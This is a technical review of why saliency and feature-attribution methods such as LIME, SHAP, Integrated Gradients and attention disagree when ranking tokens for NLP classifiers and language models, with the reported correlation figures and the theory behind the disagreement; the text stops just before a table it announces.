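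The study used five datasets. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews, capped at 240 tokens. The other three contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, whether two questions are duplicates. The study applied the saliency methods to 500 random test examples per dataset for each of the three trained copies of a model. Every method that needs a baseline input used the padding token, so differing baselines cannot have caused the low agreement.

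The average tau between methods other than attention was 0.43 on the Bi-LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, so two methods on average put about 71% of token pairs in the same order on the Bi-LSTM and 55% on DistilBERT. The table gives the averages for each dataset and the values for two individual pairs of methods.

| Dataset | All pairs, Bi-LSTM | All pairs, DistilBERT | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, Bi-LSTM | The same, DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, Bi-LSTM | The same, DistilBERT |
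|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The "all pairs" averages exclude Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. Neely and colleagues left these two pairs out because each SHAP variant adapts the method it is paired with, which inflates their agreement. Including them would raise the overall averages to 0.50 and 0.19. Even these closely related methods reached a tau of only about 0.5 on DistilBERT.

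Agreement fell most on SST-2, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ordered 93% of token pairs the same way on the Bi-LSTM but 52% on DistilBERT. Agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP fell just as far, although both are meant to approximate Shapley values. Reporting "SHAP scores" for a transformer without naming the variant therefore omits a choice that can reorder nearly half of the token pairs.

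DistilBERT was the more accurate model on all five datasets, so a weaker classifier doesn't explain the gap in agreement. Besides having a different architecture, DistilBERT was pretrained on a large body of general text and splits rare words into pieces. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

On the Bi-LSTM, the methods agreed much more on single texts (0.66) than on pairs of texts (0.27). On DistilBERT, they agreed about equally on single texts (0.10) and pairs (0.11). The lowest agreement was 0.003, between LIME and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT's Quora predictions, which is about what two unrelated rankings would give.

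Attention agreed about equally poorly with the other methods on both models (0.18 on the Bi-LSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT). On DistilBERT, however, the other methods agreed even less with each other (0.11). DeepLIFT, for instance, averaged 0.22 with attention rollout, 0.11 with Integrated Gradients and 0.08 with LIME. Rollout would therefore score fairly well if methods were judged by agreement.

The Bi-LSTM's attention weights were a poor basis for comparison. When Neely and colleagues gave every word the same weight, the model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original on every dataset. Since accuracy depends so little on the learned weights, there is little reason to expect a ranking of words by those weights to match a ranking by their effect on the output.

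Jukić and colleagues used the same two kinds of model as Neely and colleagues and four of the same methods, so their measurements offer a partial check. For the six pairs among those four methods, including the closely related ones, Neely and colleagues' figures on DistilBERT average 0.19 for SST-2 and 0.26 for IMDb. Jukić and colleagues found 0.15 on short sentiment texts and 0.18 on film reviews. The results differ much more on the Bi-LSTM, where Neely and colleagues' averages are 0.87 and 0.78, and Jukić and colleagues' are 0.50 and 0.47. The low agreement on DistilBERT looks reproducible, while agreement on a Bi-LSTM seems to depend a good deal on how people train it or set up the methods.

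### Two sentences with a tau near zero

In 2022, Neely and colleagues republished the same figures with coloured examples from DistilBERT. In one example, the SST-2 sentence with "technically", the maps look alike despite a mean tau of 0.01. Every method except Integrated Gradients clearly highlights that word.

The other example pairs "But there are many more who still need our help" with "10,000 people still need our help". Its mean tau is slightly higher, at 0.05, but here the methods highlight visibly different words, so a person explaining the model's judgement would give a different account depending on the method.

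An average of 0.11 can arise in at least two ways. The methods may differ mainly in how they order minor words, or they may disagree about the most important ones, and only the second would mislead someone who looks at the top few words. Neely and colleagues did not report how common each is. Pearson correlations gave them similar results, so differences in the order of minor words are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

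### News text, defendants and photographs

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six saliency methods agree on text, tables and images. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient method, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

Their text model was an LSTM that sorts sentences from the AG News collection into four topics with 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions on all 7,600 test sentences and compared the top 11 words. Rank agreement, which counts only words that both methods rank in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence would score about 0.02. Rank agreement can be 0 even when two methods choose the same top three words, as they did in the nap sentence, so Krishna and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as disagreement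 on over 90% of the top features.

Other measures show more agreement. The gradient method and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with 25% expected by chance. LIME's Spearman correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. For normally distributed scores, those ranges correspond to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.27 to 0.42 and 0.13 to 0.27, not far from what Neely and colleagues found with a Bi-LSTM on pairs of texts.

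The tabular data covered criminal defendants, with seven features each, and German loan applicants, with twenty. On these data, the gradient method agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two. For the neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some people.

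Agreement was lower on the loan data than on the defendant data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because the loan data has more features. Some of the gap would appear even if the rankings were random, because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 with seven features to 1/20 with 20.

They also found that methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on a logistic regression. This fits the drop in agreement from Bi-LSTM to DistilBERT and suggests that agreement declines as models become more complex. However, three or four small models are weak evidence that the trend extends to large language models.

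Agreement on images ranged from strong to almost none. On the standard image classifier ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels, large regions that follow the outlines of objects, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Since both the methods and the units they scored differed, it is unclear which caused the gap. Adding up the pixel scores within each region would have allowed a direct comparison.

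Some evidence suggests that agreement depends on the unit the methods score, such as a pixel or a superpixel. LIME and KernelSHAP fit nearly the same regression, but they agreed less on the text and tabular data than on superpixels. Ranking a few regions is also easier than ranking tens of thousands of pixels, most of which hardly affect the output.

Sarpong and Commey summarise these experiments as showing median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. That summary fits much of the text data, but not the superpixel results or the pairs of methods within each gradient group.

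### What data scientists do with conflicting maps

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, all of whom worked at American technology or finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

A separate online study had 25 participants (the paper's introduction gives 24), about half from universities and half from companies. Each saw five pairs of maps for predictions about defendants and rated how much the two maps in each pair agreed. In 68% of their answers, participants said the maps "mostly" or "completely" disagreed. The researchers picked the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. According to the paper's appendix, they chose for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best. If so, participants saw conflict even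 in the cases where the rankings were most alike.

Participants who saw any disagreement then said which map they would rely on. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements it appeared in, and gradient times input in 7%.

The reasons they gave were mostly about the methods rather than the prediction. About a third cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23% said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Another third said that one map matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

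Reputation seems to have strongly influenced the choice of method. Integrated Gradients was among the four most popular choices, and 86% of the reasons given for choosing it were that its paper was better. Gradient times input was rarely chosen, even though the two methods usually gave similar rankings on this dataset.

At the end of the study, 19 participants answered questions about their own work. Fourteen said they encountered disagreement between saliency methods, and three of the remaining five had not paid attention to it. Seven of the 14 followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best software documentation. Another five had no way of resolving a conflict, and the other two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore comes from 12 of the 14 people. The result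 is a useful warning about practice, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

### Newer models and generative language models

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of the BERT transformer, on random strings of 20 full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn. They then recorded which token each saliency method ranked highest in many such strings. With the gradient method, the top token was in the first position far more often than in any other position. With Integrated Gradients, the top tokens were spread across positions but were more often full stops than commas.

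Methods that behave so differently must often highlight different tokens in the same string. The result extends the evidence of disagreement to a recent architecture, but ModernBERT is still a classifier with only 149 million parameters, and a task without any signal may exaggerate the disagreement.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of several tokens. This agrees with the earlier findings but adds little evidence for them, because it comes from a preliminary look at selected sentences.

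In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) come closest to comparing saliency methods on larger generative models. They fine-tuned three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify text and ran Integrated Gradients and a version of Grad-SHAP on them. To test plausibility, they scored each method against word rankings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also masked the top words for some methods. They did not correlate the methods with each other, but they printed the ranked words for two texts and two of the models.

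One text is a complaint about a phone that makes a "shrieking noise" and is headed for the "trash". On Llama-3.2-3B, Integrated Gradients ranks "scheduled", "dont" and "conference" highest, while SHAP ranks "trash", "directly" and "noise" highest. Nine words appear in both methods' lists, and the rank correlation (tau) between their orderings of those words is −0.06. The methods agree more on Qwen3-4B, where they share three of their top five words.

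The other text is an abusive message with eleven content words. The top-five lists share two words on Llama and three on Qwen, while random lists would share between two and three on average. The two methods are closely related, and Neely and colleagues left such pairs out of their averages because they agree too easily. Four pairs of lists are far too few to estimate how much the methods agree, but they show that the conflict can occur on models with billions of parameters.

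In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) ran six attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion and gradient times input, on six models that write free text, using seven prompts. The models had up to 1.7 billion parameters. They too compared the methods by other means, mainly by removing or replacing tokens and measuring the effect on the response.

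*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports higher agreement, with Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among Integrated Gradients, another gradient method and SHAP. The paper ranks 116 features of a language model's internal activity instead of words, and the scores explain a small classifier that reads those features. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods agree on token maps of a full model.

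Together, the newer results make it likely that saliency methods conflict on generative models too, but they provide no average comparable to the 0.11 for DistilBERT. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that rank training documents. It computes Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap for each test example, then averages the results. Applying the same procedure to saliency methods' token rankings would give the missing average.

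Anyone who applies a saliency method to free text must first decide which output to explain. Joshi and colleagues point out that each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a word in the prompt can influence a later token through an earlier one. Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single token by scoring the probability of the whole response. The same method could rank the prompt's words differently for the first word of an answer than for the whole answer.

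## Why two methods rank the same tokens differently

Two saliency methods can rank the same words in opposite orders even when neither makes an error. Take a model with three inputs, each 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$f(x) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

The first two inputs could be the two instances of "great" in a review. Either one alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1, so adding the other changes nothing. The third word always adds 0.4, so the output is 1.4 with all three words present and 0 with none. The table gives the scores for the full text, with a baseline of zeros.

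| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | effect of a very small change |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | drop when this word alone goes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | share of the rise from 0 to 1.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | average effect over all orders of adding the words |

Tau-b (Kendall's tau with a correction for ties) is −1 between the first two methods and the last two, because the first two words tie in both rankings and the other two pairs of words are in opposite orders.

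All four rows are correct. Someone who wants to lower the output by deleting one word should use occlusion, which shows that only deleting the third word has any effect. To find out where the 1.4 came from, they should use Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, because the other two methods leave 1.0 of it unexplained.

No set of three scores can match the drop in output for every combination of deleted words. Deleting the first two words together lowers the output by 1, but their occlusion scores add up to 0. Deleting the first and third lowers it by 0.4, but their Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.9. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call a method "sensitivity-n" when the scores of any $n$ features sum to the drop from removing them all. Occlusion has this property for single features,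 and Integrated Gradients has it for all the features together. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied have it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same scores.

The methods disagree because of the joint effect of the first two words. Each word raises the output by 1 on its own, but together they raise it by only 1, so their interaction is −1. Shapley values assign half of this interaction to each word, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Occlusion assigns all of it to each word, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) proved in *GRANITE* that whenever two methods treat missing features in the same way, any difference between their scores consists entirely of interaction terms. The theorem covers methods that remove features, so it does not extend directly to gradients.

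### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account that includes gradients. They show that eight methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model $g$ to the real model $f$ around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the changed input. The fitted coefficients are the saliency scores. The methods differ in the changes they make (the neighbourhood) and in what $g$ has to match.

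| Method | Changes to the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | add random noise | slope |
| Gradient | add noise that shrinks to nothing | slope |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | add random noise | output |
| Integrated Gradients | scale the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | slope |
| Gradient times input | scale it by a factor close to 1 | slope |
| LIME | remove random sets of features, weighted by closeness to the original | output |
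| KernelSHAP | remove random sets of features, with Shapley weights | output |
| Occlusion | single out one feature at a time | output |

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has an error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear model. In the three-word example, slopes of (0, 0, 0.4) match the function exactly near the full text. Near the empty text the function's slopes are (1, 1, 0.4), so the same explanation fails there.

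The neighbourhood matters even when the model is linear. If $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the methods that add noise return the weight $w_i$, and the others return $w_i x_i$. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose value after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Someone who puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second ends up with \$105,000 and \$10,000 respectively. Gradient times input ranks the first investment higher because it contributed more to the total, while the gradient ranks the second higher because an extra dollar would earn more there.

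This difference explains why Krishna and colleagues found two conflicting groups of methods on tabular data, one containing the gradient method and the other containing Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues found the same split on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fell into the group with Integrated Gradients.

The two papers give opposite advice. Han and colleagues recommend the noise-adding methods for continuous data because these recover the weights of a linear model. Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know what a feature's presence contributed, which favours the methods that measure that contribution. The second view is more convincing for text, because a word is either present or absent and a slightly altered embedding usually corresponds to no word. Han and colleagues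 also rule out continuous noise for such inputs and recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion instead.

Their account explains why exact versions of two methods can differ, but not how much they will differ on a particular model. It also leaves out DeepLIFT, which has its own rules for passing scores back through a network.

### When different formulas give the same scores

Ancona and colleagues worked out when DeepLIFT matches other methods. They also covered epsilon-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that works backwards from the output score, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Epsilon is a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero.

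They showed that both methods amount to multiplying the input (for DeepLIFT, its difference from the baseline) by a modified gradient. At each nonlinear unit, the ordinary gradient uses the slope. Epsilon-LRP uses the unit's output divided by its input, and DeepLIFT uses the same ratio with both measured from the baseline. Two equivalences follow:

- Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input if all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into 0. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are the same.
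- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms (added constants) and every nonlinear unit outputs 0 when its input is 0.

All three methods therefore give the same attributions in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does too, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

DeepLIFT is often close to Integrated Gradients in other networks too, but Ancona and colleagues found that it breaks down when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Their example is

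$$h(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At the input (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.75 of this rise to the first input and 0.25 to the second. DeepLIFT, in the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse, gives 1 to each input, so its scores violate completeness by summing to 2 instead of 1.

Every attention layer in a transformer multiplies vectors computed from the input by weights also computed from the input. This could help explain why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed so poorly on DistilBERT in Neely and colleagues' experiments. But an LSTM also multiplies in its gates, and the two methods agreed closely on short sentiment texts when applied to the Bi-LSTM. Jukić and colleagues found a tau of only 0.35 between the methods on a Bi-LSTM and the same sentiment dataset, which fits the multiplication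 explanation better. Multiplication is a plausible cause of the disagreement on transformers, but the Bi-LSTM results must also depend on something else, perhaps how the software handles the gates.

### Checking the output and the unit

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for investigating a conflict between two maps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output number and score the same unit, such as a token or a word.
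2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

It makes sense to run the early checks first because they take little work and a mismatch there makes the later ones pointless. In the three-word example, occlusion and Shapley values pass the first three steps but still rank the words in opposite orders. The remaining step is to examine the model for interactions and other properties that make methods disagree.

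A token's score can change a great deal depending on whether the method explains a logit or a probability. Suppose a word adds 2 to the logits of both "positive" and "negative". Its score for the "positive" logit is high, but its score for the probability of "positive" is zero, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. With generated text, the methods also have to explain the same part of the response. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a saliency method for language models that reason in writing, adds up the log-probabilities of a chosen span, so two runs with different spans explain different outputs.

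Changing what counts as a feature can reverse a ranking. If the first two words of the example are treated as one feature, occlusion gives 1 to the pair and 0.4 to the third word, the same order as Integrated Gradients.

Real methods also seem to differ in which token of a phrase they pick. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Among 1,963 two-word phrases that several methods had singled out, such as "the ships", the gradient method picked the noun in 1,951. In 899 of those, gradient times input picked the determiner ("the").

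Gradient times input and two versions of Integrated Gradients also put punctuation in about a tenth of their top-four places. Nearly every text in the dataset is two sentences ending in full stops, so punctuation could hardly have helped the model choose a label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find the right part of a sentence but miss the exact word.

They therefore expected better agreement on phrases than on tokens. Agreement was 0.69 for phrases and 0.61 for tokens, on a scale where 0.5 means two methods share nothing. Both scores are only about 0.03 above chance, so the evidence that methods agree on phrases is weak. The researchers estimated chance agreement by shuffling each method's own scores and applying the dynamic rule, which gave averages of about 0.66 for phrases and 0.58 for tokens. Their first test used random selections and gave lower chance scores, 0.57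 and 0.54, which made the margin look larger for phrases than for tokens. However, that test selected four tokens per text, and the dynamic rule, which produced the methods' scores, selects more.

The noun and determiner counts are still useful for comparing two maps by eye. A conflict between "the" and "ships" may not matter, but Kamp and colleagues point out that the choice between a word and its modifier matters a lot in some tasks. In "not good", for instance, the two words suggest opposite labels.

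### Baselines and missing words

In the three-word example, changing the baseline changes how Integrated Gradients ranks the words. Suppose each word occurs in half of all texts, and the user takes the average text, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), as the baseline. The first term then stays at its maximum along the whole path, and the scores become (0, 0, 0.2), which moves the third word from last place to first.

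*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, describes the common remedy of averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. This makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but it is not neutral. If the three words occur independently, averaging over all possible texts gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.2), which also ranks the third word first.

Methods that don't require the user to choose a baseline may still have one. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) identifies an implicit baseline for gradient-based methods as well as for Integrated Gradients.

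Researchers still have no standard way to blank out a token in a language model's input. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a model's uncertainty about its answers, sets the token's embedding to zero. *DeltaTrace* replaces it with the embedding of the end-of-text token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and argues that this avoids inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

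*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that for most current models. It also uses a mask token, but its model is a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask comes to represent a missing word. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such placeholder, and the paper argues that zeros and padding are just as foreign to their training. This is the stronger argument, because a token can represent absence only if training gave it that role. BERT-type models were trained on masked words, so a mask token is a reasonable choice for them.

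Methods that remove features face a further choice about what replaces a missing word. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options:

- A fixed reference value replaces it.
- The method draws replacements from the data without regard to the words that remain (marginal).
- The method draws only replacements that fit the words that remain (conditional).

After "San", for example, the conditional version would often fill the gap with "Francisco", so removing "Francisco" would change little.

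The choice of what replaces a missing word can reverse a ranking of Shapley values. In the three-word example, the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) with a fixed reference of zero. With random replacements they are (0.125, 0.125, 0.2), because a missing "great" is often replaced by another "great".

Herbinger and colleagues separate this cause from interactions with a model of four features:

$$F = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

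$X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high. With marginal replacement, the effect of $X_4$ on its own is $2x_4$. With conditional replacement, it also includes the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$, even though that term of the model does not depend on $X_4$. The difference disappears when features are independent, but words in a sentence rarely are independent.

One remedy is to divide the data into regions where the causes of disagreement are weak. Suppose $X_2$ is equally often 1 and −1, and the effect of $X_1$ with every other feature present is $3x_1x_2$. Over all the data, the average effect of $X_1$ on its own is zero, so the two measures disagree. Where $X_2 = 1$, both give $3x_1$. This works for a table with a few columns, but it is less clear how to divide sentences in the same way.

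Changing the replacement values can also make a single method produce conflicting maps. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied occlusion to a model that detects floods in satellite radar images. They varied only the size and shape of the covered patches and what replaced them, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. The size of the effect may not carry over to text, but the problem is similar because a filler token may have a meaning for a language model, much as a grey square has a physical meaning in a radar image.

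### Samples and steps

LIME and KernelSHAP test only a random sample of the possible texts, so two runs of the same method can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation while testing how sorting numerical features such as age into bins affects the two methods. LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Binning changed LIME's ranking less than rerunning LIME did.

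The paper lists this noise as one of three possible reasons LIME and SHAP responded differently to the bins. Another is that LIME's linear model has an intercept, which can absorb a general shift in the output, while SHAP must distribute that shift among the features. The experiment could not distinguish among the three explanations.

A simple check is to run each method twice with different random seeds and compare the two runs. If two LIME runs on a sentence have a tau of only 0.6 with each other, a tau of 0.5 between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence that the methods conflict. Using more samples should bring the two LIME runs closer.

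Integrated Gradients involves no randomness if the baseline is fixed, but using too few steps can also change its ranking. In the three-word example, three equal steps with the gradient taken at the end of each give scores of (0.33, 0.33, 0.4), which wrongly rank the third word first. These scores fail the completeness check because they sum to 1.07 instead of 1.4.

### Causes in the model

When the settings match and the errors are small, the remaining cause is the model itself. Jukić and colleagues suspect representation entanglement. The vectors $h_i$ that a Bi-LSTM or transformer computes from the embeddings $x_i$ and their context can become so similar that each represents the whole sentence more than its own token. This makes it hard to trace the prediction back to individual tokens with a saliency method.

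They tested the idea by training models with a penalty against such similarity. One penalty, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector $\bar h$ of the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

It equals 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction. The other penalty, tying, keeps each vector close to the embedding of its own token:

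$$\text{tying} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - x_i\rVert_2^2$$

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of one penalty. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT.

| Data | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Short sentiment | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Question type | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
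| Film reviews | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset and changed the F1 score by at most 0.02. The rankings still differed considerably, with a mean tau of 0.24 to 0.36.

Tying increases agreement, but these results only partly support the entanglement hypothesis. Conicity targets the similarity between vectors more directly, yet it did not increase agreement on two of the four datasets. Another possible explanation is that tying makes the model treat each token more independently, which weakens interactions and brings the model closer to linear. Methods should then agree more because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, they coincide on a linear model.

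Tying doesn't help someone with conflicting maps of an existing classifier, because it requires retraining and the new maps would explain the retrained model.

Jukić and colleagues also found that agreement depends on how easily the model learned an example. They called an example easy if the model classified it correctly after each of the five passes through the training data, ambiguous if it did so after only two or three of them, and hard if it never did. The table gives the mean Pearson correlations without a penalty.

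| Data | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Short sentiment | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Question type | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Film reviews | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

They had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for its label, so small changes to any one token hardly affect the prediction, and gradient-based methods have little to measure. In line with this, the model's representation of a text was less sensitive to changes in the embeddings when the model was more confident (correlation −0.39).

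The three-word function behaves the same way if its inputs can take values between 0 and 1. At (1, 1, 1), the evidence is more than enough to bring the first term to its maximum, and the methods disagree. At (0.45, 0.45, 1), the first term is still below its maximum, and all four methods rank the first two inputs above the third.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations, and DistilBERT was the only transformer in the study. With tying, agreement rose for all three groups, but it was still highest for ambiguous examples (0.59 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for easy ones). A team that measures agreement only on its classifier's most confident predictions will therefore probably get a lower figure than one that also includes borderline cases.

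## What agreement and disagreement can show about correctness

Since exactly computed rankings can conflict, a low correlation between two methods doesn't by itself prove that one of them is wrong. Agreement as evaluation often treats it as proof. Papers seldom spell the argument out, but it needs four premises:

1. A trained model has one correct ranking of the tokens in a given input.
2. The established methods come close to that ranking.
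3. Two methods that are wrong will usually be wrong in different ways.
4. The correlation coefficient reflects the differences that matter.

If all four premises hold, a new method that correlates well with established ones is probably faithful, and one that correlates poorly probably isn't. The premise about the coefficient often fails on long texts, where filler words dominate Kendall's tau. A better coefficient can fix this, but failures of the other three premises are harder to fix.

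### Whether a model has one correct ranking

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so when methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful and possibly all are. They accept that people may still find more than one explanation plausible.

If there is one correct ranking of the tokens, disagreement between two methods sets a minimum for their combined error. Whenever they place a pair of tokens in opposite orders, one of them must have that pair wrong (ignoring ties), so their error rates add up to at least the share of pairs on which they differ. At the average tau of 0.11 for DistilBERT, that share is about 45%, so at least one method gets more than 22% of the pairs wrong, though the calculation doesn't show which one.

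If there is a single correct ranking, disagreement between two methods proves that at least one of their rankings is wrong, but agreement can't prove that either is correct. Identical rankings have the same error rate, which could be anything from zero to 100%.

Neely and colleagues (2021) doubt that there is a single correct ranking of tokens. They argue that a ranking may capture only a small part of what a model does, so many different rankings could summarise it equally faithfully. They give the example of a sentence pair in which two words together signal a contradiction, and ask which word is more important. They reject the use of agreement to evaluate methods, under which their own results would mean that at most one of the tested methods comes close to the truth on DistilBERT.

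The dispute depends on whether "importance" names one quantity. Canada is larger than Nigeria by area but smaller by population, and both measurements are correct. Similarly, a trained model is a fixed function, but it has a slope at the input, a drop in output when a word is removed, and an average effect of adding each word. For the three-word function with two interchangeable words, occlusion ranks the third word first and Integrated Gradients ranks it last, and both calculations are exact. The premise of Jukić and colleagues is true only after someone specifies which quantity to rank.

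*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) adds that a score gives a feature's local effect relative to a baseline that depends on the method. A feature with a large coefficient can therefore score close to zero when its value is near the baseline. The paper concludes that ranking features by score size for one input can't show which of two features is more important, though it can help show whether a feature matters at all.

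Some conflicts can't be excused this way, because the methods are meant to estimate the same thing. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet with the same padding baseline they ranked 48% of token pairs in opposite orders for DistilBERT on short sentiment texts. Neely and colleagues say this shows only that the two methods aren't interchangeable, not that either is wrong. That seems too lenient, because if the Shapley values for that model and baseline are definite numbers, at least one of the methods misorders at least 24% of the pairs.

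### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

The best-known reply to Jain and Wallace doesn't dispute the use of agreement to evaluate explanations. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation experiments convincing but criticize the other half of Jain and Wallace's paper, which replaced a model's attention weights without changing its output. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights jointly with its other parameters. Weights that a researcher picks separately for each text don't come from any trained model, so they aren't an alternative explanation of a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", and finding a second explanation wouldn't refute that claim.

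"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The simplest is to train the model with equal attention weights on every word and see whether its performance drops. The F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news data, reasoning that a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's paper came from the newsgroup posts, where the model barely needed attention.

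Another test measures how much attention varies among eight models trained on the same dataset with only the random seed changed. On short sentiment texts, attention was surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much between seeds that the replacement weights' difference from the original weights seemed less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter combined the remaining two tests. They trained an adversarial model to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. They then imposed each model's attention weights on a much simpler classifier, which sees each word without its neighbours. The table gives this classifier's F1 scores.

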